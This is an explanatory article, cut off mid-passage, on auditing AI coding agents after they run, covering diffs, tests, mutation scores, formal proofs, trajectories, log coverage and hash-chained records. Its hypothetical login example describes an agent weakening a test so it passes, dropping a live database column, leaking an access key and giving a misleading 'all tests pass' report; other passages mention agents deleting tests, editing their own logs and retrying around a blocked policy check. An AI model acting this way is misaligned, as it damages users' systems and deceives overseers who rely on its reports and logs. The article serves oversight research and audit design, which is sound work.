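# Auditing AI coding agents after execution: what can be checked and what escapes inspection

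## What a coding agent produces, what it changes, and when an audit can look

A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it read files, edit code and run commands over many steps. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two examples. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent works through it and returns changed files with a short message about what it did. Someone then has to decide whether to accept the work. An audit after execution is an inspection that begins once the agent has acted, whether or not anyone has used its output yet.

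How much an audit after execution can discover, and how much harm it can still prevent, depends on what the agent did during the run. Edited source files remain available for review, but a command that deletes rows from a database takes effect as soon as it runs and may leave the source files unchanged.

### From the request to the final message

An ordinary program, which engineers call the harness, runs the model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for one action such as a file edit, a network request or a shell command (a line of text that tells the operating system to run a program). If the model returns a tool call, the harness carries out the action,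 adds the result to the text so far and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model returns a final message. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a small research agent, Ark, whose entire loop fits in 18 lines of Python. Because a language model retains nothing between queries, the program has to keep a history of calls and results and draw on it for every new query. Any agent of this design therefore keeps some record of the run, at least while it is working, but that record may not outlast the run. Ark drops its working history when the run ends and relies on another module to record traces. Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine. The same documentation describes a typical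 run for a request to fix failing tests, in which the agent runs the test suite, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again.

What an agent can change depends on its tools. Ark can list, read and search files, run the project's tests and return a patch. It leaves behind only the patch and any effects of running the tests. Claude Code can run any command that its user could run. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) points out that such commands carry the privileges of the user or automated pipeline that started the agent. An agent with this access can therefore change running processes and system configuration during an ordinary task.

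The ordered record of one run is its trajectory. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, write it as a sequence. With slightly simpler symbols than theirs:

τ = ⟨ u, (m₁, c₁, o₁), …, (mₖ, cₖ, oₖ), f ⟩

A run starts with the user's request *u*, continues through *k* rounds and ends with the agent's final message *f*. Each round contains the agent's messages *m*, its tool calls *c* with their arguments, and the observations *o* that the tools returned. Messages contain plans, assumptions and claims, while observations contain error output and test results, so a reader can compare the claims in *f* with the earlier results. The order of events also matters. If a failing test passes after the agent edits the source code, the edit is probably a repair, but it may not be if the agent edited the test instead, and the final message can be the same in both cases.

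An observation is only what a tool returned, which may be much less than what the tool did. The record may also contain only an outline of the reasoning behind a call. In Bolin's sample record, the shell command and its output are readable, but the model's reasoning appears as a short summary next to an encrypted block.

### Four things an auditor can examine

Most reviewers start with the delivered files. They usually read them as a diff, which shows the lines added and removed in tracked files between the start and end of the work. On GitHub and similar sites, the diff arrives in a pull request, a proposed set of changes that takes effect in the project only when someone merges it. Reviewers can also read the agent's report, its own account of what it did, which is usually the final message. A log is a stored record of actions kept by the agent's program or by an outside system, such as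 a saved trajectory or a database server's list of queries. Finally, an auditor can inspect the outside systems directly, such as the tables in the database, the software on the machine, or the messages in somebody's inbox.

A side effect is a change the agent makes outside the files it delivers, and side effects are common even in routine work. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of about 7,400 tasks in code writing, file management and interaction with the system. A language model read the execution logs for changes to the environment that the task did not require, such as installing packages or altering system settings. It found such changes in up to 53% of runs on tasks that asked the agent to run or test a function. The tested models date from 2025 and the count depends on a language model's reading of logs, so the figure is a poor guide to newer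 agents. Whatever the true rate, a benchmark that scores only whether the agent completed the task does not detect these changes.

The log does not fully make up for this, because it can record a command without recording what the command did. A file-edit call contains the change, but a shell command names a program, which may do things its name does not suggest. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and compiles a project afresh. A file in the project defines what "clean" does. In one of the paper's two workspaces it deletes the build folder, and in the other it deletes the source code and the repository's history, but the log would show the same command for both.

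Some harnesses do not fill the gap. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces the description of a shell tool that returns a command's exit code and printed output but does not track which files the command touched. Similarly, Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code's undo feature covers edits Claude makes through its file-editing tools but not changes that shell commands make to files.

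A gap of this kind can make a rule impossible to check. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three results of checking a rule against a log: the agent kept the rule, the agent broke it, or the rule is undecidable because the log lacks a field needed to tell. For example, if a rule requires a person to approve every change to a database's structure but the log has no field for approvals, more entries of the same kind will not show whether the agent complied.

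Seeing an output in full is of limited use to an auditor without a standard to judge it by. A supported output is one that an audit can both read and judge against some standard. This is a working definition with imprecise boundaries, not an established term. Code with tests is the main case, since the reviewer can read the code and the tests supply a standard. An altered database counts if the auditor has access to it and a description of what it should contain. A file on a stranger's server does not count, because the auditor cannot see what happened to it. Tests are a weaker standard when the agent has permission to edit them, because it can change them along with the code.

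### Execution, effect and audit

Three times matter for any act: execution, when the agent performs it; the time of effect, when the act or its output first changes something others rely on; and the audit, when somebody inspects the work. An audit can prevent harm only if it comes before the time of effect. After that, it can find the harm and perhaps limit or repair it.

A reviewer can audit a pull request before it is merged and keep a bad change from taking effect. A shell command that alters a live service takes effect as it runs, so any audit after execution is too late to stop it. *Cordon* (2026), which proposes grouping an agent's actions into transactions that a program either commits or cancels, makes a similar distinction. It treats local changes as recoverable while the transaction is open, but messages, network requests and other externally visible actions need different handling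 because releasing them may be irreversible.

Unmerged code, like a command, can take effect if something runs it. The agent runs it whenever it runs the tests, and code-hosting sites may run it as well. GitHub workflows, for example, are automated jobs that build or test a proposed change, and they can have access to passwords and other secrets. By default, a person must approve these jobs before they start on a pull request from GitHub's own agent, Copilot, as GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to drop that requirement, which GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) presents as accepting some risk for faster feedback. Where they have done so, an agent's code can run with access to secrets before any reviewer has read it.

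A command may also plant something that acts only later. Wu and colleagues tell the language model that approves commands in their system to watch for behaviour set to start at a later install, build, commit or startup. An audit that finds such behaviour before it starts can still be in time to stop it.

### The login test

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing login test in a JavaScript web application. The agent has shell access, and the machine it runs on holds a password for the live database.

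The agent runs the tests, reads the error and edits two source files that handle user sessions. The test still fails because it requires the application to refuse a login from a locked account, so the agent rewrites the test to accept any reply from the server. It installs a package that one of the edited files now needs. It runs a migration, a scripted change to a database's structure, using a script already in the repository. The script connects to the live database instead of a test copy and deletes a column. To diagnose a remaining error, the agent uploads an error log containing an access key to an outside analysis service. The agent then reports, accurately, that all tests pass.

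The table below applies when the agent's program logged every tool call and its full output, and the reviewer looks before anyone merges the pull request or starts its workflows.

| Act | In the diff? | In the log? | In an outside system? | Can a check before merging still prevent harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits two source files | Yes | Yes, with the changed lines | No | Yes |
| Weakens a test | Yes | Yes, with the changed lines | No | Yes, if the reviewer notices |
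| Installs a package | In part: the new entry in the list of dependencies | The command and its printed output | On the agent's machine: the installed files and anything their code did | For the project, yes; for the machine, not if the package's code has run |
| Runs a migration on the live database | No | The command and its printed output, which may not mention the column | Yes: the column is missing | No |
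| Sends an error log with a key to an outside service | No | The command and the file's name, perhaps not the key | Yes, on a server that the auditor may have no access to | No |
| Reports that all tests pass | No | Yes, as the final message | No | Yes, if the reviewer runs the original test |

A reviewer who reads only the diff sees the source edits, the weaker test and one new dependency, but not the two acts that have already done damage.

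The package is the mixed case, and the point at which it can take effect has recently changed. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, used to run a package's install scripts automatically during installation. Installing a package could therefore do harm immediately. Version 12, which GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July, runs these scripts only if the project explicitly allows them. That gives a reviewer more time, but not much in this example, because the agent then ran the tests, which load the package.

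The dropped column can be restored only if someone saved its data beforehand, because rollback means restoring an earlier saved state. *CoAgent* (2026) gives the example of the command that deletes an entire database. Nothing can reconstruct the data once the command has run, so a tool that offers an undo must first copy the database's structure and rows.

No copy would help with the uploaded key. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) classes a side effect as irreversible when the software running the agent cannot restore the earlier state on its own, and gives sending an email and posting to a public channel as examples. Uploading the key is also irreversible. The owners can issue a new key and cancel the old one, but this is a compensating action, which offsets the first action without erasing it. It does not undo anything somebody did with the old key in the meantime. A trial run would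 not have been a full safeguard either. *ShellVis* (2026) observes of shell scripts that nobody can anticipate in general how a remote host will respond to a request.

Researchers and toolmakers hold four views on where to put the effort in cases like this one: inspect the finished code, also inspect the record of the run, check each action before it happens, or make actions reversible and check them afterwards. Many systems combine these approaches, but time and money spent on one are not available for the others. The choice depends on four disputed questions: how many defects people and tools find by checking finished code, whether the agent's own report can be trusted, whether the record includes everything the agent did, and what an audit can still achieve once an action has taken effect.

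## The view that the finished code is what to inspect

People who hold this view judge an agent's work by the files it delivers and see little need to study how it produced them. Their main argument is that the delivered code is what will run. An agent may try several bad fixes before it finds a good one, but only the version in the pull request can reach users. A reviewer can check that version as often as necessary, using tools the agent did not choose and without relying on the agent's account. If the check happens before anyone merges or runs the code, it can also catch problems before they cause harm.

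Code hosts have long worked this way. GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* describes the pull request as "the audit log, the governance layer, and the social contract", and argues that the developer who merges code is accountable for it even if a model wrote it. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot cannot approve or merge its own pull requests, and the person who requested the change cannot approve them either. Copilot can push to only one branch (a separate line of changes in the repository), and a firewall limits its internet access. The case for inspecting only the code is strongest under restrictions like these, because the agent has few other ways to affect anything.

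Advocates of formal proof want a machine to do most of the inspecting. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, writes that he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He expects developers will eventually stop reading such code, just as they no longer read the machine code a compiler produces. In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a process in which a person writes down what the program must do, an AI writes the program and the proof, and a small program checks the proof. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, adds that this checker must be separate from the AI, and sees a conflict of interest where one vendor supplies both. GitHub is such a vendor, since it offers both a coding agent and a model that reviews the agent's code. De Moura also has an interest, because he created Lean, the language and proof checker he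 recommends.

### Tests and planted faults

Suppose a website must lock an account after five failed logins, and an agent writes this Python function to decide whether a login may proceed:

```python
def may_log_in(failures, password_ok):
    return password_ok and failures <= 5
```

The function is wrong. After exactly five failures the site should refuse every login, but `5 <= 5` is true, so someone who guesses the right password on the sixth attempt gets in.

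A test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected answer. Suppose the project has three tests for this function. It should accept a login with the right password and no failures, refuse one with a wrong password and no failures, and refuse one with the right password and nine failures. All three tests pass. Together they run every line and make each of the two conditions both true and false, so the usual coverage measures, which count the lines and branches that tests run, show no gap. The results show that the function gave the expected answers for those three inputs on the machine that ran the tests.

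A test can miss a fault by not triggering it, or by triggering it without detecting it. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) define these terms in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*. A test triggers a fault if the faulty program's output differs from a correct program's, and detects it only if the test's expected answer also exposes the difference. None of the three tests above triggers the fault. A fourth test, with five failures, would. But if the agent took the expected answer from its own code, that test would expect the site to accept the login and would pass. In experiments by Hamidi and colleagues where models wrote both the code and the tests, the tests triggered about a third of a set of deliberately difficult faults but detected only 1–2%.

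Mutation testing checks how well a program's tests detect faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on every copy. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) defines a test as killing a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill, usually excluding those that behave exactly like the original, since no test could kill them. Common tools are mutmut for Python and StrykerJS for JavaScript.

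Three mutants of `may_log_in` show what the score can reveal:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| `and` becomes `or` | Killed: a wrong password now gets in, and a test fails |
| `<=` becomes `<` | Survives: all three tests pass |
| `5` becomes `6` | Survives: all three tests pass |

The score is one in three. Both surviving mutants pass every test, although the one with `<` is the correct program and the one with `6` is worse than the original. Their survival shows that no test checks the exact limit, but someone who knows the site's rule has to say what the limit should be. *MuMuTestUp* (2026), a system that updates tests automatically, separates mutants on lines that no test runs from mutants that survive even though a test runs the line. It treats the second kind as a sign of weak assertions, the statements that compare results with expected answers. Here the assertions are adequate, but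 the tests lack an input near the limit.

Even a perfect mutation score can leave the fault undetected. If the agent adds one test that expects the site to accept a login after five failures and another that expects a refusal after six, the tests kill all three mutants but also pass on the faulty code. The score measures how sensitive the tests are to small changes in the code, not whether their expected answers are right. A low score can still be a useful warning that the tests miss faults. *SWE-bench Verified* is a set of real repair tasks with tests that the agent does not see, and *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reports that those tests killed only 77.1% of 1,962 mutants planted in code that agents had patched. It is less certain how well planted faults represent the mistakes that models make, since Hamidi and colleagues found that test suites chosen by mutation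 score triggered model-written faults no more often than suites chosen by coverage.

### Static analysis and scans

Static analysis examines code without running it. A tool such as GitHub's CodeQL models how data moves through a program and searches for known dangerous patterns, such as text from a web form that reaches a database query unchecked. A pass means the tool found none of these patterns in the code it could analyse. `may_log_in` would pass, because `<=` is ordinary code and the tool has no access to the site's rule about five failures.

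Scans for secrets search files for text that matches known formats of passwords, access keys and tokens. A pass means the scanned files contain nothing in a format the scanner recognises. Dependency scans look up the outside packages a project uses. GitHub checks each package Copilot adds against a database of security advisories, looking for malware reports and vulnerabilities rated High or Critical. A package with a less severe vulnerability passes, and so does a malicious package that nobody has reported yet.

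New malicious packages are a particular problem with coding agents because models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, warns in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that attackers register these invented names and publish malicious code under them. It therefore recommends treating packages less than 30 days old with suspicion and automatically blocking those below a minimum age. Such a block can stop a malicious package before anyone has written an advisory about it.

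A large part of these checks' appeal is that they take little effort and run again on every change. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026) explains that, by default, Copilot runs the project's tests, its linter (a checker for style and simple errors) and security scans, and tries to fix any problems they find before it asks for review. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) extends the security scans to agents from other companies, including Claude and Codex. Administrators can switch off individual tools for Copilot, and users can dismiss findings from GitHub's code-quality scans that they consider irrelevant. A reviewer who sees a clean result therefore needs to know which tools ran and which findings users dismissed.

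### What a proof establishes

A formal proof can cover every possible input, which no set of tests can do for most programs. It needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, write the usual form of the claim with logical symbols, which in simpler notation come to:

for all s and t: if φ(s) holds and program P takes s to t, then ψ(s, t) holds

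Here *s* is the state before the program runs and *t* is the state when it finishes. The claim covers only inputs that satisfy the precondition φ, and the postcondition ψ specifies what must be true of the result. A program that never finishes satisfies the claim automatically, so termination must be proved separately.

Suppose the agent specifies that whenever `may_log_in` returns true, the password was right. This is true for any number of failed attempts, and a proof checker will accept a proof of it. But the specification omits the lockout, the property that matters here. A function that refused everybody would also satisfy this specification.

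People overlook gaps of this kind. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an automated check found that it did not require the result to include all the common elements, so a function that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

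That check evaluates a specification much as mutation testing evaluates a set of tests. A specification is sound, relative to a set of examples, if it accepts all the correct outputs. Its completeness is the share of altered, incorrect outputs that it rejects. Reversing the correct answer in each of the three tests above for `may_log_in` gives three incorrect outputs. The specification rejects only the one that lets in a user with a wrong password. It accepts a login after nine failures. A reviewer who saw a completeness of one in three would have reason to distrust the specification, even though none of the tests checks the limit of five itself.

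A better specification would require the function to return true exactly when the password is right and there have been fewer than five failures. The proof would then fail, and the checker could return five failures as a counterexample. However, an agent that derived the specification from its own code would write "at most five" and prove the wrong rule. Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is correct. His article describes TiCoder, a system that has the user judge whether sample inputs and outputs are right. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. For `may_log_in`, one question about a login after five failures would be enough to reveal the error.

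The main objection to proof used to be the amount of work it took. Kleppmann cites the seL4 microkernel, a small operating-system core whose 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify. Models have quickly reduced that work. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports that off-the-shelf models produced code with an accepted proof for 82% of specifications in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Those figures are a year old and probably understate what current models can do. The benchmark supplied the specifications, so it did not test whether anyone had chosen the right ones. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to shift to choosing specifications as proofs take less work.

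De Moura's main example shows how proofs and tests can support each other. Claude translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte) returns the original. Two functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy that theorem, but they would fail zlib's existing tests, which the translated library had already passed.

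Even with the right specification, reviewers have to trust the proof checker and the software around it. Lean keeps the part that checks proofs small, and slides by Lean (2026) list several independent versions of it, whose disagreements can expose errors. Lean has still had serious errors. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used a bug in every stable Lean release up to 4.33.1 to make a bogus proof of the theorem appear correct. The developers have since released a fix. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer writing as kirancodes fed random inputs to a verified version of zlib and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that runs Lean programs. The proof about zlib did not cover the runtime.

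### Where machine checking ends

The study by Zhai and colleagues combines two tools, K and Lean, and shows more exactly which parts of an argument a machine checks. K is a framework in which engineers write down the rules of a programming language, which define how each instruction changes a program's state. K can then use these rules to run programs or prove claims about them. Lean checks some of the remaining mathematics.

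One of the paper's examples is a loop that starts with a number *n*, adds it to a running sum *s*, lowers *n* by one, and repeats until *n* reaches zero. The agent claims that if the loop reaches a point where *s* = S and *n* = M, the final sum will be S + M(M+1)/2. K works through one round by the language's rules, which gives *s* = S + M and *n* = M − 1. Applying the same claim to the remaining rounds leaves an equation:

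(S + M) + (M − 1)M/2 = S + M(M + 1)/2

This is ordinary arithmetic, and an automatic solver or Lean can prove it. Neither tool can check whether the user wanted this sum, whether the rules in K match the real language, or whether someone translated the program into K correctly.

Each of these gaps led to errors in the project. An early rule for remainders gave 1 for 7 mod −3, where Python gives −2, so proofs that used it described a language slightly different from Python. The specification for a function that splits text into words recognised only four of Python's 29 whitespace characters. Agents also wrote claims that left out difficult inputs, for example by covering only N ≤ 0, where a loop never runs and there is almost nothing to prove. In one set of 124 attempts, 31 excluded inputs that the task required, and a separate check on input coverage rejected them. All 124 attempts used an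 artificial language in which familiar symbols had swapped meanings, so the rate may be lower in ordinary programming.

Zhai and colleagues then tested whether auditing the specification could find what the proofs had missed. They prepared 12 pairs of packages, with a program, its specification and its proofs in each package. One package in each pair was sound, and the other had a planted defect: a postcondition that was too weak, a proof about different code from the source, incorrect language rules, or an unjustified shortcut in the proof. All 24 packages passed their K proofs. GPT-5.6 Sol then examined each package without knowing which were defective. It accepted all 12 sound packages and identified all 12 defects, two of them on a retry after the provider's service had failed.

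This is good evidence that a successful proof does not show that the specification is adequate, since the proofs alone could not separate the two groups. It is weaker evidence that models can reliably find the defects that proofs miss, because the sample was small, the authors planted the defects and chose tasks that were easy to inspect, and one expert among them confirmed the labels. Even for the completed audits, the 95% interval for the share of defects found runs from 76% to 100%.

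The study also shows a limit to de Moura's claim that "A proof cannot be gamed." In one defective package, an added rule skipped the incorrect body of the program and asserted the required result. De Moura's claim is reasonable only if somebody else has fixed the specification and the rules of the language, and the agent cannot change either.

### Review by people and models

A reviewer can use knowledge that is in neither the code nor the specification. Someone who knows the five-failure rule and tries the value five will find the fault in `may_log_in` almost at once, but without knowing the rule, a reviewer will see a sensible-looking limit.

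GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* suggests starting with changes to the automatic checks, because some agents make failing checks pass by removing tests or skipping steps. It then recommends following one critical path through the code from input to output, trying zero, maximum and empty values. For a bug fix, it recommends requiring a new test that fails on the old code, which gives some assurance that the test detects the bug.

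An approval shows that a particular person accepted the change, but its value as evidence about the code depends on what that person read. According to OWASP, agents routinely change files outside the request, and reviewers who concentrate on the requested change miss those edits. OWASP therefore advises reading every changed file and not approving from the description alone. A model can first check for style problems, missing error handling and obvious logic errors. GitHub's guide and OWASP both treat this check as a prerequisite for human review, not a replacement for it. The K study suggests that models can also do harder work, but the auditor there had the task's requirements and tools to rerun the proofs. An ordinary reviewing model may have only the diff and a short description.

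### Which outputs have a good standard

A standard is worth most to an auditor when it does not come from the agent. On that basis, the kinds of output fall roughly into this order, from the best standard to the worst:

| Output | Best available standard | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Code with tests | Tests that someone other than the agent wrote, perhaps with a specification | Behaviour that no test or specification covers |
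| Configuration and build files | Format rules, security policies and the previous version | What the file does on the machine that uses it |
| Generated tests | Mutation score, and results on deliberately broken code | Whether the expected answers are right |
| Explanations and other free text | A reader who compares each statement with the code | Reasons and intentions, and anything outside the code |

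Configuration and build files rarely have their own tests, but they can be checked against rules that do not come from the agent. OWASP recommends special scrutiny for files that run automatically during installation, building or deployment, and recommends fixing outside components in GitHub workflows to an exact version. GitHub's guide suggests read-only permissions as a default. A tool can check much of this, but it cannot easily check whether a valid file will deploy the right service to the right machine.

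Generated tests rank lower because they often lack an independent source of expected answers, even when they are well written. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) finds Claude's tests no weaker than tests by people. But results depend heavily on what the agent has to work from. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), the mutation score of tests by OpenAI's Sol fell from 25.5% to 4.0% when the developers' own documentation replaced the benchmark's detailed specifications. Some generated tests check nothing. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) measures these with a vacuous-test rate, the share of passing tests that still pass after an empty stub replaces the code. This rate exposes useless tests but doesn't show whether the remaining tests expect the right answers. Generated tests would rank higher if there were an independent specification or a trusted reference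 program.

On this view, the agent's free text comes last because reviewers can check only some of it. They can test a statement such as "this function now refuses locked accounts" by running the function, but no general tool can check whether an explanation is complete or determine why the agent chose one approach over another.

### The checks applied to the login test

In the login example, these checks work well on the delivered files. The original test still fails when run against the edited source files. Mutation testing would expose the weakened test even if a reviewer missed it in the diff, because a test that accepts any reply from the server kills almost no mutants in the login code. A dependency scan can look up the new package.

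The checks miss three things:

- **The dropped column.** The delivered files hold no trace of the migration, and the tests will pass if they use a separate database that still has the column.
- **The uploaded key.** A secret scan covers the files in the repository, not a log that the agent sent elsewhere.
- **What the package did on the agent's machine.** The scan can report a known problem with the package, but not which files its code read or changed when the agent ran the tests.

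More tests or a stronger proof of the login code would not reveal any of these facts, because they concern what the agent did during the run, not the code it delivered.

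## The view that the record of the run must be inspected too

Suppose the agent in the login example works on the same request twice. Both times it makes the same edits, weakens the same test, adds the same package and needs help with one remaining error. In the first run, a program on the developer's machine reads the error log and returns a diagnosis. In the second, the agent sends the error log, with the access key in it, to an outside service, which returns the same diagnosis. The two pull requests are identical, so any test, scan, proof or careful reading of the code must give the same result for both. A reviewer who wants to know whether the key has leaked needs evidence from outside the code, most obviously the trajectory.

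That is the main argument for inspecting the record of the run as well as its product. Supporters also expect the record to help reviewers check the code itself, for example by showing when a test began to pass.

The same argument applies to the record, since nobody can tell two runs apart by reading identical records. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically over their lifetime, but a list of events can still omit a detail an auditor needs.

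### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues set out what an auditor needs in order to reach a defensible verdict about something an agent did. They write the verdict in five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here *s* is the action under audit, *c* is the context in which it happened, ν is the finding that it complied with a stated rule or violated it, *r* is whoever or whatever was responsible, and σ is the record's protection against tampering. Each part depends on one condition:

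| Condition | What the auditor has to establish | How it could fail in the login test |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | The log names the migration script but not the database it connected to |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context it happened | The log omits an earlier attempt that a safeguard blocked |
| Policy checkability | Whether it broke a rule | The log has no field for approvals |
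| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was behind it | The log shows the command but not the project instructions that called for it |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is trustworthy | The log is a text file that the agent could have edited |

For the first condition, the paper separates coverage from fidelity. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that have any entry in the log. Fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that those entries preserve. Suppose three actions matter in the login test (the installation, the migration and the upload), and reconstructing each requires three fields: the command, its target, and the data it changed or sent. A log that holds only the commands has a coverage of 3/3 but a fidelity of 1/3, so it cannot show that a column disappeared.

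Lifecycle coverage concerns whether the record includes whole phases of a run, such as retries and approvals. In the paper's example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only a query for customer records and the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell whether the email was an ordinary message or a successful attempt to get around the check. The paper measures both the share of phases that the record covers and how much activity the missing phases contained, because a missing phase may contain one step or a thousand.

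These measures are easier to define than to compute, because they compare the record with what happened, and an auditor often has only the record. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest running an agent under a reference harness that logs everything and scoring the ordinary log against the harness's log. A team could learn from this how good its logging usually is, but not whether the log of a particular run is complete.

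Responsibility is even harder to establish. The chain behind the migration runs from the script back through the shell tool and the agent to the developer who made the request. A log of the whole chain shows who passed work to whom, but not whose part changed the outcome, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, that depends on what would have happened otherwise. Somebody also left a password for the live database on the machine, probably long before the run began, and no log of the run will record who did this.

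Nian and colleagues call the five conditions jointly necessary, which follows almost directly from their definition of a verdict. It is less certain that the five are sufficient, since they give only an informal argument for this. Their definition of an auditable run requires each measure to reach a threshold, but they don't say where to set the thresholds. They also have not yet carried out a complete audit of one system.

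Their evidence that current systems fall short is also indirect. A scan of six open-source agent projects with the authors' own tool produced 617 security findings, but these concern careless handling of inputs rather than poor record-keeping. Such counts should also be treated with caution, because when the authors ran a later version of the tool on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic triage classed 615 of the 680 raw findings as likely false positives.

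### What one missing field does

The condition on policy leads to the paper's one formal result, a proposition about structural rules. These are rules that a program can check, such as "a person must approve every change to the live database's structure before it runs". According to the proposition, if a field needed to check such a rule is missing from every log entry that could help to decide whether the rule was followed, the question can't be settled from the log.

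Suppose every entry in the login test's log has four fields: time, tool, command and output. The rule requires at least the time, the command and the approval. S contains the migration and any step at which somebody could have approved it. The proof is short:

1. Pool all the fields that the log preserves for any step in S. The pool is {time, tool, command, output}.
2. To decide the rule, every field in F must be in the pool.
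3. Approval is in F but not in the pool, so the rule is undecidable.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which the paper takes from its definition of decidability. A comparison of two runs shows why the definition is reasonable. In the first run, the harness asks the developer to approve the migration and she agrees. In the second, the migration starts without her being asked. The harness writes the same log entries both times, so a program that checks the log must return the same answer for both runs, even though the agent broke the rule only in the second.

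The authors say that this is not a deep result. It is also narrow, since it concerns only what a given log can settle. If the developer gave her approval in a chat program that keeps its messages, an auditor can add those messages to the evidence. If the output field happens to contain the words "approved by", the log does include the information, though in an awkward place. Even a log with every required field can lead to a wrong answer, because the contents may be wrong.

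The result matters most to whoever designs the log. Later analysis cannot recover a field that left no trace there, so before the agent runs, a team has to decide which rules it will want to check. Even with this planning, the team cannot check some rules, such as "The agent must not disclose anything that could identify a customer", because they depend on the meaning of a text. The paper leaves such rules as an open problem.

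### Protecting the record from later changes

An auditor who finds every necessary field still has to ask whether somebody changed the log after the run. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

- Level 0, none: anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a sign.
- Level 1, append-only: the storage does not allow anyone to delete or reorder entries, but no cryptographic link ties one entry to the next.
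- Level 2, hash-chained: each entry carries a value that depends on all the entries before it.
- Level 3, signed: a digital signature lets an outsider verify the entries without relying on the system that produced them.

Claude Code saves a session in a plain text file, which is at level 0 unless somebody adds protection. If the agent under audit can run any command its user could run, it may be able to rewrite the record of its own session.

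A hash chain relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length. The same text always gives the same value, and with a good function nobody can in practice find two texts that share one. In a chain, the hash of each entry also covers the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry and h₀ is an agreed starting value. Let e₁ be the test run, e₂ the migration and e₃ the upload. Suppose someone later edits e₂ so that the migration appears to have run on a test copy. An auditor who recomputes h₂ gets a value different from the stored one. The forger can also replace h₂, but then h₃ no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

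A forger can recompute every hash, since the function is public. An auditor can therefore detect the change only with a trustworthy copy of a later hash, or with a signature made using a key the forger does not have. The harness could, for example, send the final hash to another organisation's server when the run ends. A copy of the final hash also lets the auditor detect whether somebody has removed entries from the end, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain.

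None of this helps with an entry that never existed. If the harness failed to log the migration, the chain would be:

h₁ = H(h₀, e₁), h₂ = H(h₁, e₃)

Every link verifies, because verification compares the stored entries with the stored hashes, and even an incomplete list of entries can have correct hashes. Numbering the entries would make no difference, because the harness would have given the upload the number two.

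A chain protects false entries as well as true ones. If the migration script prints "no changes made" after deleting the column, the log will contain that sentence and the chain will preserve it. Similarly, signing an old log can show that nobody has changed it since the signing, but not what happened to it before.

Few systems seem to protect their records even to this extent. Nian and colleagues found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches they reviewed. Wang and colleagues found none in the published descriptions of the systems they compared, though a system may have protection that its description leaves out. Technical difficulty is probably not the reason, since Aegis, a gate for tool calls that shares some authors with *Auditable Agents*, already writes signed, hash-chained entries while an agent works.

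### From a claim back to its evidence

A complete and well-protected log may still run to hundreds of entries, most of them irrelevant to the reviewer's question. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that runs beside an unmodified Codex session and arranges its record around the agent's claims. An ordinary program first extracts the messages, tool calls and results from the saved transcript. A language model then groups them into units of work, such as a command with its output, and into phases, such as inspecting, executing and validating. The model also adds labelled links to show, for instance, that a unit of work *uses* or *produces* a file, or that a result *supports* a claim.

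For the claim "all tests pass" in the login test, the relevant part of such a graph would look like this:

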